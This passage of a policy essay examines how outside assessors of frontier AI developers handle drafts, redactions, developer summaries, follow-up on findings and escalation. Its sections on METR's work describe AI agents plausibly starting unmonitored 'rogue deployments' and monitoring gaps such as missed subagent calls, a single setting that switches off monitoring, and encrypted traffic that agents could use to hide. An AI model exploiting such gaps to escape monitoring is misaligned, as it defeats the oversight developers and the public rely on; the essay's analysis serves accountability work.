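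The count of 400 is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers references, so one criticism that appears five times in a draft could count five times. Supervisors in any audit office should also delete claims that the evidence doesn't support, and the total doesn't show how many deletions were of that kind. The Egyptian audit is more troubling because the office removed the criticism along with more than half of the pages.

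If the auditors' account is right, though, the inspector general's own managers softened the reports. The case doesn't show that USAID officials persuaded the office to make changes when they commented on a draft, and hiding the drafts from USAID would not have stopped the managers from making the cuts. The problem also seems to extend beyond one office. POGO's *New Report of IG Concealment* mentions a series of recent reports about other inspectors general who allegedly hid or edited negative findings.

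The deletions became known because earlier drafts survived and reporters obtained them. AI assessors should therefore keep every draft, and a team member who disagrees with a cut should be able to publish that disagreement in the report. Embedded assessors need to arrange this in advance, because their working notes may have to stay on the developer's premises. If the developer holds the only copy of the first draft, nobody else can check what changed.

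The objection still has some merit. The research on unconscious bias suggests that an assessor who wants to be invited back may make each concession sincerely. But an owner that never sees the findings can't correct them. Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it the critical conclusions of the 2024 review of GCC High. If so, the company had no chance to dispute them or to supply what was missing.

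As a simple compromise, the assessor could deposit a dated copy of the draft with a third party before the developer sees it. The third party could be whoever commissioned the work or, if no outside party did, another assessor that has signed the same confidentiality agreement. The developer could still comment freely, but the assessor would know that someone could later compare the draft with the final report, and would have to be able to defend each change. The assessor should deposit the draft before any closing meeting of the kind CMS holds, because otherwise the most awkward findings might never appear in it.

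### The owner's summary of the findings

Many people will learn about an assessment from the developer's summary rather than the assessor's report. OpenAI includes such summaries in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe how it tested them. OpenAI also reviews and approves what the assessors publish, checking for accuracy and confidential information.

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with assessors. The extracts require assessors to submit their publications for approval but give them no matching right to check OpenAI's summaries. OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, so the full contracts may include other terms. But one extract counts the assessor's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. An assessor bound by those terms would probably need OpenAI's permission to publish evidence that a summary was misleading.

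A summary can mislead without containing anything false. A developer in Anthropic's position could truthfully write that METR had reviewed its case and agreed that the risk was very low. Readers would not learn that METR found the evidence inadequate and had relied on its own tests. The writer might not have meant to deceive anyone. An employee who has to finish a system card by the launch date may simply look for the assessor's conclusion and leave out the reasoning.

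The survey dispute was about a summary too, though Anthropic was summarising its employees' answers rather than an assessor's findings. METR also publicly disputed Anthropic's later account of how much its AI development had sped up. METR could publish its disagreement in both cases, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the May review. An assessor that cannot publish its objections might have no way to respond if a developer misreports its work.

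AI contracts could adapt FedRAMP's rule that assessors must verify how a cloud company presents their summaries. Such a contract could provide that:

- the developer shows the assessor every passage about its work at least three working days before publication;
- the assessor can correct any statement about what it did, found or concluded;
- if the developer refuses a correction, the assessor can publish one immediately, without the developer's approval.

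The first two rights depend on the third, because without it a developer in a hurry could ignore the corrections. The assessor would still have to protect real secrets, but it can usually say, without revealing any, that a summary left out its main reservation.

It would be simpler for the assessor to write the summary paragraph. The developer would print it in full or leave it out, and could add a reply underneath. This would also suit a tight launch schedule, since the assessor could write the paragraph as soon as it finished the report.

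Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review how it estimated the harm someone could do by retraining them. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This resembles the Yellow Book's requirement that auditors answer the agency's comments, except that here the developer answered its reviewers. But OpenAI compiled the record itself, so readers have to trust that it described the rejected recommendations fairly. They could check this if OpenAI printed those recommendations in the experts' own words.

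Anthropic published criticism of its August 2026 risk report alongside the report. The criticism came from an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, which the company had asked to review the draft. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them deserved a fuller response than it had time to give, according to The Next Web. Readers could therefore see an objection that the company had not fully answered, although a developer's own model is no substitute for an independent assessor. Outside assessors could ask developers to publish their objections in the same way.

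An assessor's right to correct summaries of its work should continue after publication. A developer may cite an assessment of one model, perhaps a year later and in a single sentence, as evidence that the next model is safe. The assessor should be able to correct that sentence, because by then it may know that the new model differs in ways that matter, or may have found a mistake in its own work.

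## Deciding what is published, redacted or withheld

An assessor can publish a correction, or anything else it learned while working with a developer, only if their agreement allows it. Assessors usually promise confidentiality before they see any secrets, so the agreement also has to specify what they may reveal afterwards and who decides.

### Four degrees of control

A developer may be able to veto a report, approve its text, redact certain kinds of information, or do no more than read it shortly before publication. Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's monitoring software missed 30 of 100 harmful actions by AI agents, and concludes that the monitoring is inadequate. The table shows how each power could affect what the public reads in this case.

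| Developer's power | What the public might read | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Publication veto | Nothing | Nothing from the lack of a report, though a harsh report is credible if one appears |
| Approval of the text | "The software caught most harmful actions" | The assessor probably believes each sentence, but may have had to cut its main criticism |
| Redaction of named categories | "The monitoring is inadequate", without the figures | The conclusion is the assessor's own, but readers may be unable to check it |
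| Advance notice only | The full finding, perhaps with the developer's reply | The report contains what the assessor chose to publish |

A developer's veto over publication can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because an assessor that wants its work published may leave out criticism it expects the developer to reject. A harsh report published under a veto is still good evidence of what the assessor thinks, since the developer had a reason to stop it and didn't. A favourable report is much weaker evidence, because readers can't know how many unfavourable ones the developer stopped.

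A developer with the right to approve a report's text can ask the assessor to cut one paragraph without readers noticing, even if it would be embarrassed to suppress the whole report.

The effect of a redaction right depends on how broadly the agreement defines it. A right to remove passwords and customers' names does readers no harm, but a right to remove any non-public information covers nearly everything an assessor sees inside a company. The broader right could work like a veto unless the agreement exempts the assessor's conclusions.

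### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 evaluation

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI lists the evaluation among the outside reports it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. But the approval clause in OpenAI's published contract extracts does not limit the company's reasons for refusing.

The same extract treats a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI hasn't released the model when the assessor wants to publish. This matters little if the launch is a week away, because the assessor can wait. But OpenAI might decide that a model is too risky to release and keep using it internally. The assessor would then need permission to publish its results, even though the public might have more reason to want them.

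Another extract makes the contract's terms confidential too. An assessor bound by it would need permission to explain how much control OpenAI had over the assessor's report, so readers depend on OpenAI to disclose this, as it did by publishing the extracts.

The GPT-5 redactions seem to have been minor. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed them in a comment on the website LessWrong: details and wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

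Sato thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the evaluation, because METR had not intended it as a "robust formal oversight artifact". This defence is fair as long as readers don't expect more of the evaluation than METR did. METR's report included a note on its independence, but someone who learned of the evaluation from a news story or summary may not have seen the note, and could easily have mistaken the evaluation for formal oversight.

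### Four tests for redactions

When an assessor reviews a developer's own risk report, the developer may also redact the document under review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was being withheld from readers. METR judged the redactions by four tests and applied the same tests in March 2026 to Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of that report and marked each with a footnote.

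| Test | Question | METR's answer in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer remove, and how much? | Five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Broadly, though one label was too narrow |
| Balance | Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Broadly, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
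| Materiality | Does the missing text matter to the assessor's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

METR had only minor complaints about the reasons given for the redactions. It would have labelled the public-safety redaction "public safety and operational security". One of the four passages removed as intellectual property contained no intellectual property, but METR accepted the redaction because the passage was commercially sensitive. These labels matter because readers have little else by which to judge a redaction. "Intellectual property" suggests a technical method, whereas commercially sensitive information could be anything a company would rather keep from its competitors.

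In its materiality test, METR considers only whether a redaction matters to its disagreements with the report. Redacting a passage that had persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic would therefore pass the test, although readers would need that passage to follow METR's reasoning. METR addressed this gap by also stating that redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions. Other assessors should check both whether redactions matter to their disagreements and whether the redacted information greatly influenced their conclusions.

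The tests also cover only what Anthropic wrote and then removed. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR didn't consider whether the answers belonged in the public report. A developer can avoid redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of its report. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, it had no specific redactions to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Judged only by its number of redactions, this report would seem more open than the one with five.

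Anthropic had a general veto over the May review but did not use it, even though METR found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. However, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so the case can't show how the company would have treated a review that rejected its conclusion.

### The Frontier Risk Report

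METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

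METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this limit on robustness to become less reassuring within months.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication and told them this was a notice, not a request for approval. During that week, METR made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. It considered these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

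The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. The report leaves out a number of interesting supporting details without a note. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Where there is no note, readers can therefore infer only that METR thought any missing material was unimportant to its conclusions.

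METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out criticism that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

An editor with no ties to the companies might also have cut a claim that was both weak and marginal. The research on unconscious bias is a reason to worry about how METR judged which claims were weak, because an assessor that wants to be invited back may demand more proof of an unflattering claim than of a flattering one. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust. But readers can't tell from the admission how much or in which direction to adjust those conclusions, if at all.

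The lack of comparisons was probably a greater loss to readers. Someone who learns that agents at four companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment would want to know at which company this would be easiest. A company with unusually weak monitoring would also have had more reason to improve it if METR had said so. With only four companies in the study, even a carefully anonymised ranking might have identified them, so METR could hardly have compared them without upsetting at least one.

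More donations would not have removed this pressure. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but donors can't give it access to unreleased models. A commenter on METR's post about the *Frontier Risk Report* argued that the evaluator needs their relationship more than the company does.

### What silent exit hides

METR gave each company the option of a silent exit, meaning it could leave the study without the public learning that it had taken part. The option lasted until the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote its private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then left.

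In a hypothetical study of ten developers, the assessor has serious findings about four, and two of those four leave silently. The public report then covers eight developers, two of which have serious problems. Readers see a rate of 25% when the true rate is 40%, even if every sentence in the report is accurate.

The error arises because the developers with bad results are the ones that leave. If two developers had left for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage, the rate among the rest would still be 40% on average. Readers who knew that two had left could also work out that between two and four of the original ten had serious findings, or 20% to 40%.

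Nothing suggests that a company left METR's study, but the study's terms mean that readers couldn't tell if one had. METR's security rules, which protect developers' secrets, make a departure even harder to notice because few people would know enough to ask why a company was missing from the final report. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), information about non-public models, including which developer METR is working with, is among its most restricted. Only the researchers directly involved have it, and they use codenames.

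There is still a case for silent exit. Suppose that only five of the ten developers would have joined the study without it, and that one of those five had a serious problem. The report would then show a rate of 20%, which is even further from the truth than 25%, though readers might at least know who had declined if the assessor could publish its invitations. METR may have been right to accept the weaker terms for a first pilot with no legal backing, to get four large companies to take part.

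A later study could keep most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. The assessor could publish how many developers started and how many finished, without naming any. It could also let developers leave only before it shares any findings. Developers that already knew they had a problem might still leave early, but none could leave because of what the assessor had found.

### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

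After the Hugging Face break-in, the agreement for METR and Redwood Research's investigation let OpenAI redact nearly all non-public information, but the investigators could still publish the limits of their access, as Charnock and colleagues recount. The public already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI could not have dropped the investigation without people asking why. A developer faces much less pressure to publish when an assessor finds a problem the public doesn't know about.

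METR's study of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is the most detailed example of broad redaction. According to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact all non-public information except METR's main conclusions about risk.

METR had extensive access at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR extracts that mention test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share with METR. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and the detailed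 description of the data METR had seen.

In place of the missing evidence, METR provided a table of the important items, showing which it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

Readers can check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Readers can see how METR reached this estimate because the public version includes a supporting measure based on test scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions prevented METR from communicating more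 detailed estimates.

METR also reported that it had seen no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This finding matters more for the future but is much harder to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's view of them had changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its assessment. An outside expert who could see the analysis might have found a bottleneck that METR missed.

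Thezvi thinks the public report contains the part of the case that METR could make openly, and infers that the unpublished evidence is stronger. This may be true of some of the evidence, but much of it was ambiguous, and METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The unpublished evidence may therefore leave as much in doubt as it confirms, and seeing it wouldn't necessarily make readers more alarmed.

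| METR's work | Developer's power over publication | What readers learned about missing information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation (August 2025) | OpenAI approved the text | The redactions had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's automated research section (May 2026) | Anthropic could veto the review | Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence |
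| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Redaction of non-public information, and silent exit | METR noted redactions only if they were highly relevant |
| OpenAI investigation (August 2026) | Redaction of nearly all non-public information | The investigators disclosed gaps in their access |
| Anthropic acceleration study (November 2026) | Redaction of all non-public information, but not of the main conclusions | A table listed what METR could and couldn't discuss |

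Over these 15 months, METR gained more control over which conclusions it could publish, but not over which evidence. It did get better at telling readers what was missing.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the acceleration study partly on safety grounds. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that helping competitors go faster would worsen the risks that worried METR.

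The argument works best for methods. If Anthropic had found a cheaper way to train a model, a competitor could copy it from a description. The argument is weaker for evidence about the size of an effect. A competitor that reads how many hours a week Anthropic's staff think AI saves them learns that the tools are useful, but not how to build them. It is hard for outsiders to tell exactly which information would help a competitor, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to interpret that category broadly. NDTV reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that same month.

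Secrecy also protects safeguards. A report that explains exactly how an agent could evade a developer's monitoring would help the developer's engineers, but it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the agents. The assessor could describe the weakness only in general terms at first and publish the details after the developer has fixed it.

Developers can also point out that assessors are targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. These incidents are a good reason to limit what assessors store on their own computers. They are a weaker reason for redactions, since stealing a passage that is safe to publish would do no harm.

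A broad redaction right may also encourage a developer to show the assessor more. If Anthropic had shown METR much less, it would have had little to redact. The public report might then have looked more complete, but METR would have known less when it reached its conclusions. It would therefore be a mistake to rank developers only by how much they redact, and a better comparison would also include what the assessor asked for but didn't get.

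### Limits on redaction

Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope, the findings and the evidence for them, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet dealt with. The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The assessor would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The assessor would also point out any redaction that was material to its conclusions.

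Under Anthropic's terms for the embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei promised in September 2026, the company has no veto over METR's findings on risks, but evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers still need its approval to publish. The GovAI proposal would give every embedded assessor editorial control. It would also protect more of the evidence by giving developers only a narrow redaction right, which wouldn't let them remove information merely because it is non-public.

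The word "narrow" needs a definition in the contract, or the developer will supply one when the draft arrives. A workable clause could contain four rules:

- The developer may redact only information in listed categories, such as training methods, customers' data and weaknesses it hasn't yet repaired.
- Each redaction carries a label with its category, and the assessor may say publicly that a label is wrong.
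- The assessor's conclusions, its confidence in them and its account of what it was refused are exempt.
- Each redaction ends on a fixed date unless the developer gives a new reason for it.

One of OpenAI's contract extracts offers a partial precedent for an end date for redactions. It ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Developers replace their models every few months, so two years is a long time, and six months might be a better starting point for weaknesses that the developer can repair. A redaction should also end if the developer publishes the same information. McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon release its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing. If that analysis includes evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, METR should be free to publish and interpret that evidence too.

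Developers may also delay a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August 2026, and METR published the results more than ten weeks later, on 22 October. The testers had found new vulnerabilities, so OpenAI may have needed some of that time for repairs, and writing the report will have taken some too. An agreement should set a date after which the assessor can publish even if repairs are unfinished, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

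Some evidence will be too sensitive to publish under any rule, but someone other than the developer and the assessor could still read it. Thezvi suggests that Congress should want to see METR's full report on Anthropic, and supports a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper to obtain it by subpoena. Agreeing in advance to give the unredacted version to a government body with suitable security would be quicker. The body's experts could apply METR's four tests and publish the answers without revealing the secrets. Developers might reasonably fear leaks, and the government might want the information for purposes other than safety, so the agreement should limit who may read the report and what they may use it for.

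## Making sure findings are acted on

A developer can publish an assessor's full report without fixing the weaknesses it identifies. US federal agencies have a set procedure for responding to security assessments, which ends with a named official deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Frontier developers have adopted parts of this procedure.

### From the report to the decision

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out the federal sequence for acting on findings. The system owner first fixes what it easily can with existing staff and money. The authorizing official may also order immediate repairs if a weakness poses an unacceptable risk. The assessor then retests the repaired safeguards.

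The owner lists the remaining repairs in a plan of action and milestones. For each weakness, the plan gives the tasks, the resources they need, and the milestones with their completion dates. It also recommends whether to finish each task before or after the system starts running. If an agency's system doesn't record who opens patients' files, for example, the plan might assign two engineers to the problem, with half the servers keeping records by March and all of them by June.

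The authorizing official reviews this plan together with the security plan and the assessment report, and consults the official who manages risk across the agency. The authorizing official can then refuse to let the system run, or authorize it on stated conditions, either until a fixed date or subject to regular review. Only the authorizing official can accept the risk, and they can't delegate that decision. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* summary gives accountability as the purpose of this step. If an attacker later exploits a known weakness, there will be an official who decided to accept that risk.

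A weakness that the official accepts doesn't need an entry in the plan, because the owner isn't going to repair it. The weakness stays in the assessment report, and the agency watches for changes in the risk. Someone who reads only the plan will therefore miss the weaknesses the agency has accepted. An AI developer that publishes a list of planned repairs should also include the risks it has accepted.

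### Who accepts the risk

The federal procedure assigns finding weaknesses, repairing them and accepting the remaining risk to different people. An authorizing official can't also own the same system, according to *800-137*, a set of online notes on the framework. The owner has a budget and a deadline to meet, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the system fails. An assessor who also accepted the risk would have a different conflict, because after approving a system they would have a reason not to find later that it had been unsafe all along.

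Even with this separation, the official isn't neutral, because they usually work for the agency that wants the system. NIST also expects them to balance security against the agency's mission. FedRAMP's approval of GCC High shows how much the mission can influence the decision once agencies depend on a product.

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves whether the risks of their models are acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. But if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and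 the Trust must both approve the risk report. Requiring their approval here is sensible because every developer could make the same argument at once.

An outside review under this policy can also arrive after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the risk report, whereas a federal official sees the assessment before deciding. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

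The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company can therefore make a risk acceptable by changing the policy, without reducing the risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models might give relevant threat actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

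The new wording may be the better definition. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers it a reasonable main scenario, though he worries that it leaves out other ways to build such weapons. He would also make it much harder for companies to loosen their rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. An assessor could help by judging models against both the old and new versions of a threshold whenever a developer rewords it.

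### Keeping track of open findings

GAO has long followed up on its own findings. It made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025 (GAO 2026). It can't order agencies to adopt them, so it tracks what they do. It also writes to agency heads, listing the most important recommendations that are still open (Legis1).

These lists can shrink slowly or even grow. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reports that the Treasury had 34 priority recommendations in June 2024 and implemented four over roughly the next year. GAO dropped two others that no longer deserved priority and added four new ones, which left 32. The Department of Education's list grew from eight to ten because the department resolved one recommendation and GAO added three.

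GAO compiles both lists from recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out. The lists therefore leave out advice that agencies followed quickly, and they don't measure how often agencies follow GAO's advice in general. But they show that important recommendations can stay open for a long time even when a respected auditor keeps naming them in public.

GAO's way of counting closed recommendations is worth copying. It counts the four that the Treasury implemented separately from the two that GAO dropped. A single total of six "closed" recommendations would have made the Treasury's record look better than it was. The distinction matters even more in AI, because a developer can close a finding by retiring the model, but the weakness remains if the next model runs under the same faulty monitoring software.

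GAO also lets an agency update the record, but GAO makes the final judgment. In a report on the Office of Management and Budget, GAO added information the office had supplied in September 2025 but maintained that the office should fully address the remaining recommendations.

A plan with dates can mislead if its owner is free to change them. Suppose a developer promises to repair ten weaknesses by June. It repairs eight and moves the other two to December. A progress report could truthfully show 80% of the repairs complete and none overdue, even if the two unrepaired weaknesses let AI agents escape monitoring. The plan should therefore keep the original date next to the new one and show how serious each weakness is.

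### Repairs, retests and public replies

During a three-week placement at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that the company's monitoring missed calls to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed the fault in less than 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report describes no formal route METR could have used if Anthropic had declined to fix it.

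The quick repair suggests that Anthropic's engineers took METR seriously, but it is less informative about what would happen if a repair were disruptive. If closing a gap meant delaying a launch by two months, the engineers might agree with the assessor completely and still lack the authority to delay it.

A repair also needs a proper retest. NIST asks whether the repaired safeguard is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. Another fault that METR found at Anthropic shows why the last question matters. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. If a developer fixed this only by stopping agents from changing the setting, the original trick would fail, but traffic that lacked the label for another reason would still go unmonitored. A good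 retest would check whether the monitoring covers all the traffic it should.

The assessor may need to retest again after the developer next changes its systems. Charnock and colleagues give this as a reason for assessors to be continuously present, because an assessor that has left may not learn until the next review that a repair has failed or was never made.

They also want the developer to publish a response that says which recommendations it will adopt, how and by when, and why it rejects the others. The developer would then report on its progress. An invented example shows how the developer and the assessor could share one table.

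| Weakness | Developer's response | Original date | Current date | Assessor's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses subagents | Will repair | 10 March | Repaired 4 March | Retested on 20 March and works |
| One employee can switch off the monitor | Will repair | 30 April | 31 August | Still open, and serious |
| The monitor can't read some encrypted traffic | Accepts the risk, to protect customers' data | None | None | Disagrees, because agents could use this traffic to hide |

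The assessor, not the developer, should decide when a weakness counts as repaired. The third row is the most useful to an outsider because a list of planned repairs would leave it out.

Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to recommend ways of reducing risk, but its policy's rules on external review don't require the company to reply. The company also publishes a set of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it chooses the goals itself, grades its own progress and describes them as "not hard commitments". About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural promises. That review doesn't cover outcomes, so the company could pass it while an assessor's most serious recommendation remained unresolved.

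### If the developer doesn't act

Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take concerns to people with progressively more power over the developer.

| Who hears the concern | What would reach them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | All findings and recommendations | May play down awkward findings, or lack the authority to order costly repairs |
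| The board or another oversight body | Serious or unresolved concerns | Must be independent of management and able to compel action |
| A government body | Exceptional cases, such as possible breaches of the law or imminent threats to safety | May discourage developers from taking part |

They leave open what should count as serious or unresolved. An agreement could define "unresolved" with a deadline, for example by requiring that a concern go to the board if the senior employee hasn't produced an acceptable plan within 14 days. Without a deadline, a developer can keep a concern from ever counting as unresolved by continuing to discuss it.

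An oversight body also has to use its powers. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to request an external review of the company's risk reports, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The policy in force from July obliges Anthropic to carry out such a review if the Trust asks, although the review may be private. Thezvi and The Next Web both noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August risk report.

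The Trust broke no rule by not asking for a review, and it may have had good reasons. That same month, for example, METR began studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic also disclosed in this report that some of its filters against biological weapons had not been running, and a study of research speed couldn't show whether the company had dealt with that failure properly. Thezvi thinks the Trust should at least request a review next time.

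Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review without a request only if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, a review depends on the company's choice or on the Trust. A better default would be for every risk report to get an outside review unless the Trust published its reasons for doing without one. The trustees would then have to decide each time, and readers could judge their reasons.

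The most contested part of the proposal by Charnock and colleagues would let the assessor send a government body a largely unredacted report if the developer's own oversight had failed. The body might be able to investigate or compel repairs, which no voluntary assessor can do. But the developer would face greater legal and reputational risk, and might refuse to let assessors in. If several developers did so, the public could have less information than it has now.

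This objection is a prediction about how companies would behave, and their behavior would depend heavily on when the agreement lets an assessor go to the government. If the condition is "a serious concern", a developer can't foresee what an assessor will count as one. The developer has much more control if the assessor may go to the government only over an imminent danger that the board has known about for a week and done nothing to reduce. If a developer refused even those terms, outsiders would have some reason to worry.

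Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the two internal steps and adding the government as assessments mature. That seems right for most findings, but findings of imminent danger should involve the government from the start, because waiting could do the most harm there. The government body also has to be willing to use its powers, and FedRAMP was unwilling to use its own in the case of GCC High.

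### Protecting assessors who report danger

An individual assessor may believe that every agreed route has failed. Charnock and colleagues argue that the assessor should then be able to report a reasonably held concern about a serious danger or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities, without retaliation from the developer or from the assessor's own organisation. Assessors need protection from their own organisation because one that needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to keep its employees quiet.

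A clause that preserves existing whistleblowing rights helps outside assessors only if the law gives them such rights, and a law written to protect a company's employees might not cover an assessor from a nonprofit. Charnock and colleagues therefore also want the agreement itself to include exceptions to confidentiality and protection against retaliation.

Anthropic already has a reporting system that it could extend to assessors. Its staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose between at least two recipients. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and give the board quarterly updates on these reports. But under the policy, only staff can use this system. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to silence safety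 concerns covers employees, former employees and job candidates, but doesn't explicitly cover assessors.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review, except confidential information. This protection is valuable, but it doesn't help a reviewer whose evidence of danger is confidential, such as a detail of the model's design. That reviewer needs a private way to reach someone with authority.

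Charnock and colleagues concede that these protections could expose developers to more liability, and that it is hard to define which information they should cover. A developer may also want notice of any disclosure so that it can protect its secrets, but a long review could delay an urgent warning or discourage the assessor from giving one. The agreement could let an assessor report to a named authority in confidence without telling the developer first, while keeping public statements subject to the usual redactions. The developer should also promise not to end access for the assessor or the assessor's organisation because of a report made in good faith.
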